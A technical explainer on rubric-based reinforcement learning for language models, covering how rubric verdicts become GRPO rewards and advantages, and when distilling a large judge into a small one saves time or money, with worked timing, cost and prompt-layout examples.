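# Distilling a rubric-based judge into a small model for fast reward scoring in reinforcement learning

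## Rubric judges and how their scores become rewards

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains a large language model on tasks that have no single correct answer, such as giving health advice or explaining physics. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to each prompt. A second language model, the rubric judge, checks each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually specific to that prompt. The judge's verdicts are combined into a number, the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more likely and low-reward responses less likely. Large models tend to be the best judges, but they are slow and expensive to run thousands of times per training step. Some teams therefore train a small model to reproduce a large model's verdicts, a process called distillation, and use it as the judge.

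Reinforcement learning on language models is simplest where a program can check the result, for example by comparing a maths answer with the known one or running code against tests. No program can check whether medical advice is complete and suitably cautious. One older substitute is a reward model, a network that outputs a single score and is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such models overfit to superficial features like length and formatting and need large numbers of comparisons. Another substitute is to ask a language model for a mark out of ten. A rubric replaces that vague question with several narrow yes-or-no criteria, and checking a maths answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

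Gunjal and colleagues measured how much this helps. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different rewards and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. When the judge gave marks out of ten with no rubric, the trained policy scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised this to 31.7%. Rubrics written by a language model gave 32.0% if the model had not seen the reference answer and 35.9% if it had. The rubric and the reference answer each seem to add about eight points alone, and twelve together. HealthBench grades with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on them. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over plain marks was smaller, at most 7%.

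### One graded answer

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from a science dataset. The prompt is a physics exercise. An ideal gas at normal temperature and pressure has a most probable molecular velocity of 4.20 × 10⁴ cm/s and a mean free path (the average distance a molecule travels between collisions) of 7.90 × 10⁻⁸ cm. What is the mean time between collisions? The response divides the distance by the velocity and gets about 1.88 × 10⁻¹² seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as judge, returned seven verdicts:

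| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Uses the right formula, time = mean free path / velocity | Yes |
| Converts the most probable velocity to the average velocity | **No** |
| Puts the given numbers in accurately | Yes |
| Keeps units consistent and answers in seconds | Yes |
| Shows a clear path from formula to result | Yes |
| Gives a sensible number of significant figures | Yes |
| Brings in no irrelevant non-ideal effects | Yes |

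The response's final answer is wrong because the formula needs the average velocity, which is 2/√π (about 1.13) times the most probable velocity. With that correction, the answer is about 1.67 × 10⁻¹² seconds. A program that compared only final answers would have scored this response 0, but it scores 0.773 under the rubric because it meets the other six criteria.

### From verdicts to a reward

Write zⱼ for the verdict on criterion j, with 1 for a criterion that the response meets and 0 for one that it fails, and wⱼ for the weight of that criterion. The reward is

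R = Σ wⱼzⱼ / Σ wⱼ

or, in words, the weight of the criteria met as a share of the total weight. Dividing by the total keeps rewards comparable between a prompt with six criteria and a prompt with eleven. The formula is the same whether the judge sees the criteria one at a time or all in one call.

*RubricArmor* (2026) uses the simplest version, in which all weights are equal and R is the fraction of criteria met. With equal weights, the collision-time response would score 6/7, or 0.857. Its actual score is lower, so the velocity criterion must have an above-average weight. Xie and colleagues do not print the weights for this example, but a failed criterion worth 5 points out of 22 would fit, since 17/22 = 0.773.

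A judge can also return a probability for each criterion, which replaces zⱼ. Suppose a judge were certain about the six criteria that the response meets but gave only a 30% probability that it meets the velocity criterion. With the same guessed weights, the reward would be (17 + 0.3 × 5)/22 ≈ 0.84.

As an alternative to the weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues had the judge read the whole rubric and give one mark out of ten, and this variant did best overall in their experiments. The weights may also matter less than they appear to. When the same team removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, against 37.2% with them. The weighted sum is still useful for distillation because each verdict is a separate label, which a small model can learn and a person can check.

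Some criteria describe faults. Gunjal and colleagues call these pitfalls, and in RaR-Science, their set of about 20,000 science prompts, they make up 14.5% of all criteria and carry negative weights. There are two common ways to handle them:

- Xie and colleagues turn each pitfall into an avoidance criterion, which a response meets by not committing the fault, and use the absolute value of the weight. R then stays between 0 and 1.
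- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, keep the minus sign. A fault subtracts its weight, and the denominator counts only the positive weights, so a bad enough response scores below zero.

One RaR-Science rubric, for a question about the solubility of boric acid, has positive weights of 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2 and a pitfall weighted −1. A response that meets no positive criterion and falls into the pitfall scores 0 with absolute weights and −1/24, or −0.042, with signed ones. A blank response avoids the pitfall, so it scores 0.04 with absolute weights and 0 with signed ones. Xie and colleagues report the same score of −0.042 for one response in their final evaluation. Absolute weights cannot produce a negative score, so some of their scoring apparently kept the signs.

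The wording of pitfalls also needs care. In a medical rubric printed by Gunjal and colleagues, the pitfall describes a fault, that the response fails to mention a certain risk. The pitfall in the boric-acid rubric is instead worded as a requirement that the answer must not make a certain assumption. Both pitfalls carry a weight of −1. A judge that took the boric-acid wording literally would answer "yes" for a response that avoids the assumption, and a signed formula would then deduct a point for avoiding it.

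### From rewards to learning

The usual algorithm for learning from these rewards is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, called rollouts. Xie and colleagues used four per prompt in their experiments, and Gunjal and colleagues used sixteen. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, gives the standard definition, which subtracts the group's mean from the reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

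Suppose a judge gives four rollouts the scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224.

| Rollout | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The update makes the text of A and B more likely and the text of C and D less likely, with the strongest effect on A and D. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so the advantage doesn't show which sentence raised the score.

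Advantages depend only on score differences within the group, so a judge can be consistently too generous without doing harm. If it adds 0.15 to every score, the mean also rises by 0.15 and the advantages stay the same. But an error on a single rollout changes the advantages of the others too. If the judge wrongly passes B on a heavily weighted criterion, raising its score from 0.6 to 0.9, B's advantage rises from +0.45 to +1.14 and A's falls from +1.34 to +0.79, although A's score hasn't changed. Such errors can push the policy in the wrong direction even when the judge is right on average.

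Four identical scores give four advantages of zero, so the policy learns nothing from that prompt. But the nearly identical scores 0.953, 0.951, 0.949 and 0.947 give the same advantages as the scores in the table above, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the gaps. If those gaps are noise in the judge, the policy trains on noise. The version of GRPO in *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, but this reduces the magnification much only if the constant is large relative to the spread of the scores.

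The choice between absolute and signed weights for pitfalls matters less under GRPO. For any one prompt, the absolute-weight score is a fixed multiple of the signed score plus a constant. For the boric-acid rubric, it is 24/25 of the signed score plus 1/25. GRPO cancels both the multiple and the constant. The two rules therefore lead to the same advantages if the judge always gives opposite verdicts on avoiding a fault and committing it, though real judges may not be that consistent.

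### Teacher judges and student judges

The teacher judge is the large model whose verdicts a team wants to reproduce, and the student judge is the small model that learns to reproduce them. In Xie and colleagues' work, the teacher is GPT-4o and the students are open-weight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A student that matched GPT-4o's verdicts perfectly would also repeat its mistakes in judging criteria.

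A direct way to train the student is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which further trains an existing model on example inputs paired with desired outputs. In Xie and colleagues' version, each input holds a prompt, a response and the full rubric, and the desired output is GPT-4o's list of yes and no verdicts. Training adjusts the student's parameters so that it assigns those verdicts a higher probability. Distillation means that the desired outputs come from another model, so SFT on the verdicts of human graders would not be distillation. A team can also distil without SFT, for example by leaving the small model unchanged and training only a tiny classifier on its internal activations.

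In the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), the teacher supplied explanations along with its scores, and the student went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning before it graded research reports. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) replaces the single teacher with several frontier models and takes the median of their scores on each criterion, to reduce the noise from any one of them.

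Distilling a judge produces a small model that scores responses, but it is easy to confuse with distilling a policy, which produces a model that writes them. Both involve a teacher and a student, and both appear in work on rubrics. Wang and colleagues distil a policy. Their student writes a response and learns to match, at each token, the next-token probabilities of a larger model that can see the rubric. They call this on-policy distillation because the student learns from text it wrote itself. A simpler alternative is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses the teacher wrote. Both methods improve the student's answers, but neither removes the need for a judge. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 0.582 on HealthBench after distillation alone and 0.673 after further rubric-based reinforcement learning, which used a 32-billion-parameter model as the judge. Distilling the judge would have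 meant replacing that 32-billion-parameter model. A distilled judge's mistakes reach readers only through the model trained on its scores, whereas readers can find a distilled policy's mistakes in its own answers.

### Origins and spread

Distilled AI feedback is older than rubric rewards. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) had a large Google model choose between pairs of responses, trained a much smaller reward model on its choices, and noted that this "can be viewed as a form of model distillation". They also tried replacing the reward model with a language model that scored responses out of ten during training. In 60% of comparisons on a summarisation task, people preferred the policy trained on these direct scores to one trained on a distilled reward model. The researchers suggested two reasons: distillation loses information, and a reward model becomes less accurate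 as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. However, the model giving feedback in that comparison was as small as the reward model, so distillation had no large teacher to learn from and could save little computation. In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues brought prompt-specific rubrics into GRPO, also taking scores directly from their judge, GPT-4o-mini. The Step-DeepResearch team was using a distilled rubric judge by that December, and Xie and colleagues' comparison of small judges followed in August 2026.

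Rubric rewards have become common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists 19 methods, of which eight use GRPO and a ninth uses an extension of it. Its definition is loose enough to include older methods that apply one fixed set of principles to every prompt. But the list also covers agents that plan and use tools, models that interpret images, and a model that reasons about audio. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement, where teachers used them to make their marking explicit and repeatable.

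## Finding the time limit and deciding whether a smaller judge is needed

Each training step generates rollouts, grades them and updates the policy. How fast the judge has to be depends on how long generation and the update take, which varies widely. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of training runs on several kinds of task, reports that a step often takes minutes and can take more than an hour. Generating the rollouts took over 80% of the time in coding tasks but only 30–40% in some video tasks. A team therefore needs to time its own run to tell whether its judge is too slow.

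### How many judge calls must run at once

Suppose each step uses 64 prompts, with 8 rollouts per prompt and 10 criteria per rubric. The judge must then give 64 × 8 × 10 = 5,120 verdicts per step. If the rollouts take 40 seconds and grading has to fit into the same time, the judge must give 128 verdicts a second.

No single call has to be that fast, because many can run in parallel. Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, gives the number in progress at any moment:

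calls in parallel = verdicts per second × seconds per verdict

Assume that a large judge takes 1.3 seconds per verdict and a small one takes 0.08 seconds. Both figures are only for illustration.

| | Large judge | Small judge |
|---|---|---|
| Time per verdict (assumed) | 1.3 s | 0.08 s |
| Judge time per step | 6,656 s (1 h 51 min) | 410 s (about 7 min) |
| Parallel calls needed to finish in 40 s | about 166 | about 10 |

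Judge time is the total duration of all the calls, so it exceeds elapsed time whenever calls overlap. Dividing it by the 40 seconds available again gives the number of parallel calls needed.

The large judge can also meet the limit if it has the hardware to run 166 calls at once. But each call usually slows down as a GPU handles more of them, so a team should measure latency under the full load rather than on a single call, which would underestimate it.

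### Overlapping grading with the rollouts

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, give timings for a run of about this size. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts, with eight GPUs for the policy and another eight for the judge. The judge was Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, with its reasoning mode switched off. Each step had 64 prompts, 8 rollouts per prompt and an average of 11.5 criteria per rubric, which makes 5,888 judge calls. The rollouts took about 40 seconds, grading 60 seconds and the update 15 seconds. Run in sequence, the stages add up:

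step time = rollout + grading + update = 40 + 60 + 15 = 115 s

The judge doesn't have to wait for the whole batch, though. It can grade each response as soon as the policy finishes it, while the policy is still writing others. Then only the longer of the two stages counts:

step time = max(rollout, grading) + update = max(40, 60) + 15 = 75 s

The team also tried a faster judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B. It has nearly as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and it cut grading to 18 seconds.

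| | 60-second judge | 18-second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stages in sequence | 115 s | 73 s |
| Grading overlaps rollouts | 75 s | 55 s |

Once grading takes less time than the rollouts it overlaps, speeding up the judge further does not shorten the step. The step would still take 55 seconds if the judge were instantaneous or took 40 seconds. The faster judge cut grading time by 42 seconds but shortened the overlapped step by only 20.

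More GPUs could have achieved the same result. If grading speed is proportional to the number of GPUs, using twelve instead of eight would cut Qwen3-32B's grading time to 40 seconds and the step to 55 seconds without changing the judge. Under the same assumption, the faster judge could run on four GPUs and finish in 36 seconds, still within the rollout time. Once grading fits within that limit, a faster judge reduces the number of GPUs needed but doesn't shorten the step.

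The overlapped formula is slightly optimistic because grading cannot begin until the policy has finished its first response, and the last response still needs grading after the rollouts end. If the first responses in the 5,120-verdict example arrive after 10 seconds, the judge has 30 seconds left and needs 171 verdicts a second, or about 222 parallel calls at 1.3 seconds each. The required rate is even higher if most responses finish late and close together.

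Longer rollouts give the judge more time. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, also used 512 rollouts per step and overlapped grading with them where possible. They gave 16 GPUs to the policy and another 16 to the judge. Their run with a 30-billion-parameter policy used about 1,584 GPU-hours on the policy side over roughly 800 steps, or about 445 seconds a step. If the rollouts took 300 of those seconds, the judge could return 5,120 verdicts in that time at about 17 a second, which would take about 22 parallel calls to the 1.3-second judge. They also saved judge time with the same model by switching off its reasoning for criteria with a weight of 1 or 2, which had no noticeable effect on reward quality in preliminary trials.

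### What a faster judge did to the policy

Zhou and colleagues used an existing model, unchanged, as the 18-second judge, so their comparison shows what is lost by simply swapping judges. They trained the same policy with five judges and reported grading times for two. The table also gives each judge's agreement with medical experts on 940 criteria, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. HealthBench-500 is a 500-prompt version of the HealthBench test.

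| Judge | Grading time per step | Agreement with experts (kappa) | Policy's HealthBench-500 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | not reported | 0.58 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 18 s | 0.74 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 60 s | 0.76 | 56.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | not reported | 0.74 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | not reported | 0.80 | 56.6 |

The policy scored 23.4 before training. Its final score was 56.4 with the 60-second judge and 48.9 with the 18-second one. The drop is almost a quarter of the gain from training with the 60-second judge, so Zhou and colleagues understate it when they call it a slight degradation. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because three runs with the 60-second judge had a standard deviation of only 0.4 points.

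Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120B have the same kappa with experts, but the policies trained with them ended nearly eight points apart, so agreement would not have predicted the loss. A team that picks a fast judge by agreement alone could easily give up too much policy quality for speed.

The table also suggests how much of the gain a distilled judge could recover. The smallest judge was the same model as the untrained policy, and training on its verdicts still produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Better verdicts from a model of that size might recover the other third, about 11 points. Using a judge larger than Qwen3-32B brought almost no further gain, so a team would have little reason to choose a much more expensive teacher for this task.

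### Where the judge runs

A judge with its own GPUs can work while the policy writes, but it may spend much of its time idle. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *RollPacker* that a GPU reserved for a 7-billion-parameter judge used only about 22.6% of its computing capacity on average, because the judge usually had only a few responses to score at a time. They therefore put the judge on the policy's GPUs. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service, which lets two programs compute on one GPU at once, made steps up to 1.25 times as fast as sharing without it. To save GPU memory, they kept many of the judge's layers in the computer's main memory and copied them to the GPU as needed.

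Gao and colleagues also found that grading during the rollouts, rather than afterwards, made training 1.48 times as fast for a policy with 7 billion parameters, 1.35 times for 14 billion and 1.18 times for 32 billion. The larger policies were allowed longer responses, so rollouts took up more of each step and the speedup was smaller. These figures appear to come from a mixture of maths, coding and question-answering tasks, so part of the speedup comes from running code tests earlier and not from the language-model judge.

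In an ordinary run on judge-graded tasks, before any of these changes, grading took 7% of the step time and rollouts took 71%. Cutting the grading time to zero would have made that run only about 1.08 times as fast. Grading would take a larger share of the step with a larger judge or a separate call for every criterion.

Grading's share of training time can also grow when a team speeds up another step, so a judge that was fast enough may no longer be after rollouts get faster. Gao and colleagues shortened most rollout stages by setting aside the prompts with very long responses and running them together later. On coding tasks, where grading means running tests, grading then rose from 13% of the training time to nearly 22%.

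Giving the judge its own GPUs can make training slower. In *StageBreaker*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained video-generating models on six GPUs in two arrangements. In the first, all six GPUs generated the videos, then graded them, then updated the policy. In the second, two of the GPUs only graded, so grading could overlap with generation. They put the slowdown from the second arrangement at 20 to 29%. Its measured speed was 0.71 to 0.78 times that of the first, so each step took 28 to 41% longer.

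A trace of one run shows why. The two judge GPUs were idle for 64% of the step, while the other four had to generate six videos each instead of four. Those four then spent another 13% of the step waiting for the last scores.

The timings from Zhou and colleagues illustrate the same trade-off. Their 75-second overlapped step used 16 GPUs, eight for each model. If all 16 could work on every stage in turn, and each stage then took half as long, the step would take 20 + 30 + 7.5 = 57.5 seconds without any overlap. Real systems don't scale that well, and moving models in and out of GPU memory takes time. Still, the overlapped formula gives a fair comparison only if the judge's GPUs would otherwise have been unavailable to the policy. When both models take turns on the same GPUs, every second of grading lengthens the step, so a faster judge always shortens it.

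Peng and colleagues' system computes each rollout's gradient (the direction in which to change the parameters) while waiting for its score. This is possible because, in GRPO-style training, the advantage multiplies a gradient that does not otherwise depend on the score. When the score arrives, the system multiplies the gradient by the advantage. It also removes some repeated computation and moves other work to idle judge GPUs. Together these changes made steps up to 1.41 times as fast as in the arrangement where all six GPUs took turns.

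In tasks with many actions, the judge can also start before a rollout ends. In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Their judge is a 9-billion-parameter model distilled by fine-tuning on the outputs of larger models. While the computer carries out one action, the judge writes a short record of what earlier actions did, so only the final assessment has to wait until the rollout ends.

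This cut the average time for a round of interaction from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds. The time not spent on the agent's or the computer's own work, mostly waiting for the judge, fell from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. With a single written answer, the judge has no such pauses, and a criterion about the whole answer can't be scored until the answer is finished.

### Rate limits and failed calls

The calculations so far assume that the judge accepts as many calls as its hardware can handle. A commercial provider usually limits requests per minute, and 128 verdicts a second is 7,680 requests a minute. If the provider allowed 3,000 a minute, the 5,120 verdicts would take at least 102 seconds, however quickly the model answered and however many calls ran in parallel. The team could ask for a higher limit, put several criteria in each call or run a judge on its own machines.

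*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) lists failed calls alongside rate limits as a cause of stalled updates. If one call in a thousand fails, a step of 5,120 calls will average about five failures, and more than 99% of steps will have at least one. GRPO needs every score in a group before computing the advantages, so one call that hangs for 30 seconds near the end of a step can delay the whole update by that long.

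Retries solve most of this, but a team still has to decide what to do when they run out. Weng and colleagues use small programs to check word counts and similar requirements. Their system retries a program that crashes or runs too long, and eventually counts the requirement as failed. Applying the same rule to judge calls would penalise a response for a network fault. With ten equally weighted criteria, one missing verdict would take 0.1 off the response's score and change the advantages of the other rollouts too. Leaving that criterion out for every rollout in the group would keep the comparison fair.

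A team can avoid a provider's rate limits by running a student judge on its own GPUs, but any open-weight model it can host would also avoid them. Rate limits alone are therefore a reason to self-host the judge, but they only sometimes justify a smaller one.

### Training without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues remove the judge from training. In their tests, showing the rubric to the starting model raised its rubric scores by 31 to 46 percentage points. Their training method is meant to pass some of that improvement on to a model that sees only the prompt. It works like the on-policy distillation of Wang and colleagues, except that the teacher is a frozen copy of the starting model instead of a larger model. The policy writes one response per prompt, and the teacher, which can see the rubric, provides a separate correction for each token.

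With 64 prompts, this cuts a step from 512 rollouts and 5,120 verdicts to 64 rollouts and no verdicts. In Rezaei and colleagues' comparison, GRPO used 16 rollouts per prompt and went through the data five times. With one judge call per response, that took about 1.0 million calls for the medical prompts and 1.6 million for the science prompts.

The two methods produced similar average gains. Across four models and two tests in each field, training on medical prompts raised scores by 6.1 points with the judge-free method and 5.9 with GRPO. Training on science prompts raised them by 4.9 and 4.5 points, respectively. Most results come from a single run, so these differences are too small to favour either method. Individual results varied, and one model gained 3.4 points on HealthBench from GRPO but nothing from the judge-free method.

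The judge-free policies may also have made fewer false statements than those trained with GRPO. In a check of one 7-billion-parameter model's medical answers, a language model rated 30.5% of the claims false before training. The share rose to 45.1% after GRPO and to 35.1% after the judge-free method.

That comparison used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and a stronger judge changed the result. With gpt-oss-120B as the judge, GRPO scored 39.2 on the science test, against 35.9 for the judge-free method. The two were level on the medical test, at 36.7 and 36.8. The judge-free method is also limited because the policy can only learn what the starting model already does when given the rubric. It captured only about 20% of the advantage from having the rubric on medical prompts and 11% on science prompts.

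Before training, a team can have the starting model answer a few hundred prompts with and without their rubrics. If the rubrics barely improve the answers, there is little to transfer and the run still needs a judge.

### When distillation is worth the work

A distilled judge can shorten a run if grading takes longer than the rollouts even when the two overlap, or if the judge and policy take turns on the same GPUs. Otherwise, the only reason to build one is to reduce costs, either by freeing GPUs that the team can use elsewhere or by replacing paid calls.

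The savings also have to outweigh the work of collecting labels, training the student and checking it. Suppose a distilled judge saved 20 seconds per step, as Zhou and colleagues' faster judge did with overlap. Over 800 steps, it would save about 4.4 hours, or 71 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs. That would hardly justify the effort for a single run, but it might if the student were reused for fifty. The student can only be reused if later runs have similar prompts, rubrics and responses, since it may judge unfamiliar ones badly.

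The case for a smaller judge is stronger if the team pays for each verdict. A run of 800 steps with 5,120 verdicts per step needs about 4.1 million verdicts. At the same price per verdict, buying 100,000 as training labels would cost less than 3% as much as buying all of them. The team would still pay for the student's GPUs, and perhaps for sending some difficult cases to the large judge.

Before distilling a judge, a team should try an existing small model, which needs no labels or training. It should then compare the policy trained with that model against one trained with the original judge, using a third judge to score both. In Zhou and colleagues' medical run, switching to an existing small model lowered the score by 7.5 points. A distilled judge that also graded in 18 seconds would be worth using there if it recovered most of those points.

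## Splitting the rubric and scoring the criteria in parallel

Grading time depends on the judge's size and on how a team divides the rubric between calls. Each call can cover the whole rubric, a small batch of criteria, or a single criterion. This choice also changes some of the verdicts, so a team should make it before paying for labels to train a student judge.

### What each layout costs

Suppose a prompt and response total 1,500 tokens and the rubric has ten criteria of 40 tokens each. One call for the whole rubric reads 1,500 + 10 × 40 = 1,900 tokens. Ten separate calls each read the prompt and response again, for a total of 10 × (1,500 + 40) = 15,400 tokens. Suppose also that the judge writes 40 tokens per criterion for a short explanation and a verdict. That length is realistic. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-8B wrote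 about 405 tokens per response when it graded up to ten medical criteria together.

| | Whole rubric | Two batches of five | One call per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per response | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Tokens read | 1,900 | 3,400 | 15,400 |
| Tokens read if the server reuses shared text | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| Tokens written in total | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Tokens written one after another | 400 | 200 | 40 |
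| Verdicts at risk in one malformed answer | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A language model writes one token at a time, so the time it takes to score a whole rubric in one call grows with the total length of the explanations. At 20 milliseconds per token, 400 tokens take 8 seconds. If each criterion has its own call and the calls run in parallel, the score is ready when the slowest call finishes. When the longest explanation is 100 tokens, that takes 2 seconds.

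This speedup requires spare GPU capacity. A step with 512 rollouts already gives the judge many responses to grade at once, and splitting 512 calls into 5,120 adds input tokens without reducing the output tokens. When the judge's GPUs are full, grading time depends on the total work, so whole-rubric calls may be faster. Splitting helps most after the last rollouts end, when few responses remain and the policy update is waiting for their scores.

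Whole-rubric calls also fit more easily under a provider's rate limit. With a limit of 3,000 requests a minute, they cut the minimum grading time for a step from 102 seconds to about 10.

Separate calls can still be cheap. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) describe an open-source grading framework that sends one call per criterion, all in parallel. They used it to train a 4-billion-parameter policy for 50 steps, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Each step had 256 rollouts, and each rubric had about 7.4 criteria. The judge cost about $12 for roughly 95,000 verdicts, or 13 cents per thousand. At the same price, the 4.1 million verdicts of an 800-step run would cost about $520, so a distilled judge would save little money.

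If the judge scores each of ten criteria in a separate call, a malformed answer, meaning one that the training program can't parse, loses one verdict. If it scores the whole rubric in one call, a malformed answer can lose all ten. For example, when an answer has nine verdicts for ten criteria, there may be no way to tell which is missing. If 1% of answers were malformed in both layouts, a step of 512 responses would lose about 51 verdicts with either one. Separate calls would spread these losses over about 49 responses, most of them missing a single verdict, whereas whole-rubric calls would leave about five responses with no score.

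Small models more often give answers that a program can't parse. Xie and colleagues could parse all of GPT-4o's answers for 3,000 responses with the whole rubric in each call, but a 1.7-billion-parameter judge had a parse rate of only 95% on a harder set of responses, even with one criterion per call. Many servers can force the answer into a fixed structure. A template with ten slots guarantees ten readable verdicts, though they may still be wrong. The judges in *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of reasoning, fill in a fixed template, and the program retries failed calls up to three times. It waits up to 30 seconds before a retry, which would be too long for most training steps.

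### Reusing the shared text

Ten separate calls about one response all repeat the same 1,500 tokens. Prefix caching avoids processing them ten times. For each token, a language model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two calls that begin with the same text have the same keys and values up to the first difference.

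1. The first call reads the prompt, the response and the first criterion, 1,540 tokens in all. The server keeps their keys and values in GPU memory.
2. The second call arrives. The server compares it with the stored text and finds that the first 1,500 tokens match.
3. The server loads the stored keys and values, and the model reads only the 40 tokens of the second criterion before writing its verdict.
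4. The other eight calls work the same way.

The ten calls now process 1,540 + 9 × 40 = 1,900 tokens in total, as many as one whole-rubric call. Fixed instructions at the start don't prevent reuse because they are the same in every call.

To benefit from caching, all ten calls have to reach the same copy of the judge while the keys and values are still in memory. If the calls arrive together, before the first has finished processing the shared text, some servers will process that text several times. Caching also does not reduce the work of generating output, so it helps most when the verdict is a single token or the output of a small classifier, because processing the input is then nearly all of the work.

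The criterion has to come after the response in the prompt. If it comes first, the prompts differ before the response begins, and the server must process the response again for every criterion. Xie and colleagues put the criterion before the response in the prompt for small judges that write out a verdict. In their prompts for the other small judges and the whole-rubric prompt for GPT-4o, the criteria come after the response.

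Rollouts for the same prompt share text too, which makes a different order best for whole-rubric calls. Suppose the 1,500 tokens consist of a 500-token prompt and a 1,000-token response, and the policy writes eight responses to the prompt. The judge then reads this many tokens for the group:

| Layout and order | No caching | Prefix caching |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, after the response | 15,200 | 11,700 |
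| Whole rubric, before the response | 15,200 | 8,900 |
| Separate calls, criterion after the response | 123,200 | 11,700 |
| Separate calls, criterion before the response | 123,200 | 80,900 |

When a single call scores the whole rubric, putting the rubric before the response lets the server process the prompt and rubric once for all eight rollouts. But when each criterion has a separate call, putting the criterion before the response makes the judge process almost seven times as many tokens as putting it after.

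Putting the criterion last may make grading less accurate. When the criterion comes first, the model can read the response with it in mind. When it comes last, the keys and values for the response are identical for every criterion, so the model has to pick out the relevant passage afterwards. Xie and colleagues did not compare the two orders with everything else fixed. A team can do this by grading just a few hundred responses both ways, and should then keep the chosen order for both training and using the student.

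### How splitting changes the verdicts

In the collision-time example, GPT-4o failed the response on the velocity criterion but passed it on substituting the given numbers accurately. Another judge, having just explained that the velocity was wrong, might also fail the response on the second criterion, penalizing it twice for one mistake.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* measured such effects by grading the same responses in both layouts. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 88.7% of medical criteria, but all of its verdicts matched for only 36% of responses. Repeated gradings in the same layout agreed at least 98% of the time, so randomness explains little of the difference. When the researchers also shuffled the order of the criteria, Qwen3-14B kept all its scores the same for only 26% of answers to science questions.

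Scoring fewer criteria per call reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. On the science questions, where judges scored each criterion from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's joint scores differed from its separate scores by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria per call and 0.36 points with eight.

A verdict that changes is not necessarily worse. The same researchers compared both layouts with GPT-4.1's verdicts on the medical criteria:

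| Judge | Agreement, whole rubric | Agreement, separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 83.0% |

The two smallest judges did better with the whole rubric, possibly because a rubric also contains part of the correct answer. In a medical rubric from Gunjal and colleagues, one criterion gives the correct dose of sodium bicarbonate, and another is whether the response uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately. A small model might judge the second criterion better if the first is also in its prompt.

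Separate calls lose this context, and a criterion such as "explains why the second option is safer" may make no sense alone. Gunjal and colleagues instructed the models that wrote their rubrics to make every criterion self-contained, which should limit the problem. Autorubric lets a judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and the team decides whether to exclude that criterion or count it as failed.

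The strongest result in favour of separate calls comes from *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well judges can tell whether a response meets individual requirements in its instructions. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that responses meet and its accuracy on criteria that they fail, so guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Whole rubric | Whole rubric, with explanations | Separate calls | Separate calls, with explanations |
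|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.0% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4% | 70.4% | 75.5% | 82.2% |

GPT-4.1 was more accurate when it graded each criterion in a separate call without explanations than when it graded the whole rubric at once with explanations. But the selection of criteria probably exaggerates the gap. Pan and colleagues had four models grade whole rubrics and kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, so the test consists of criteria on which whole-rubric grading is unreliable. They also took many of the correct labels from the same models' verdicts in separate calls. People agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels.

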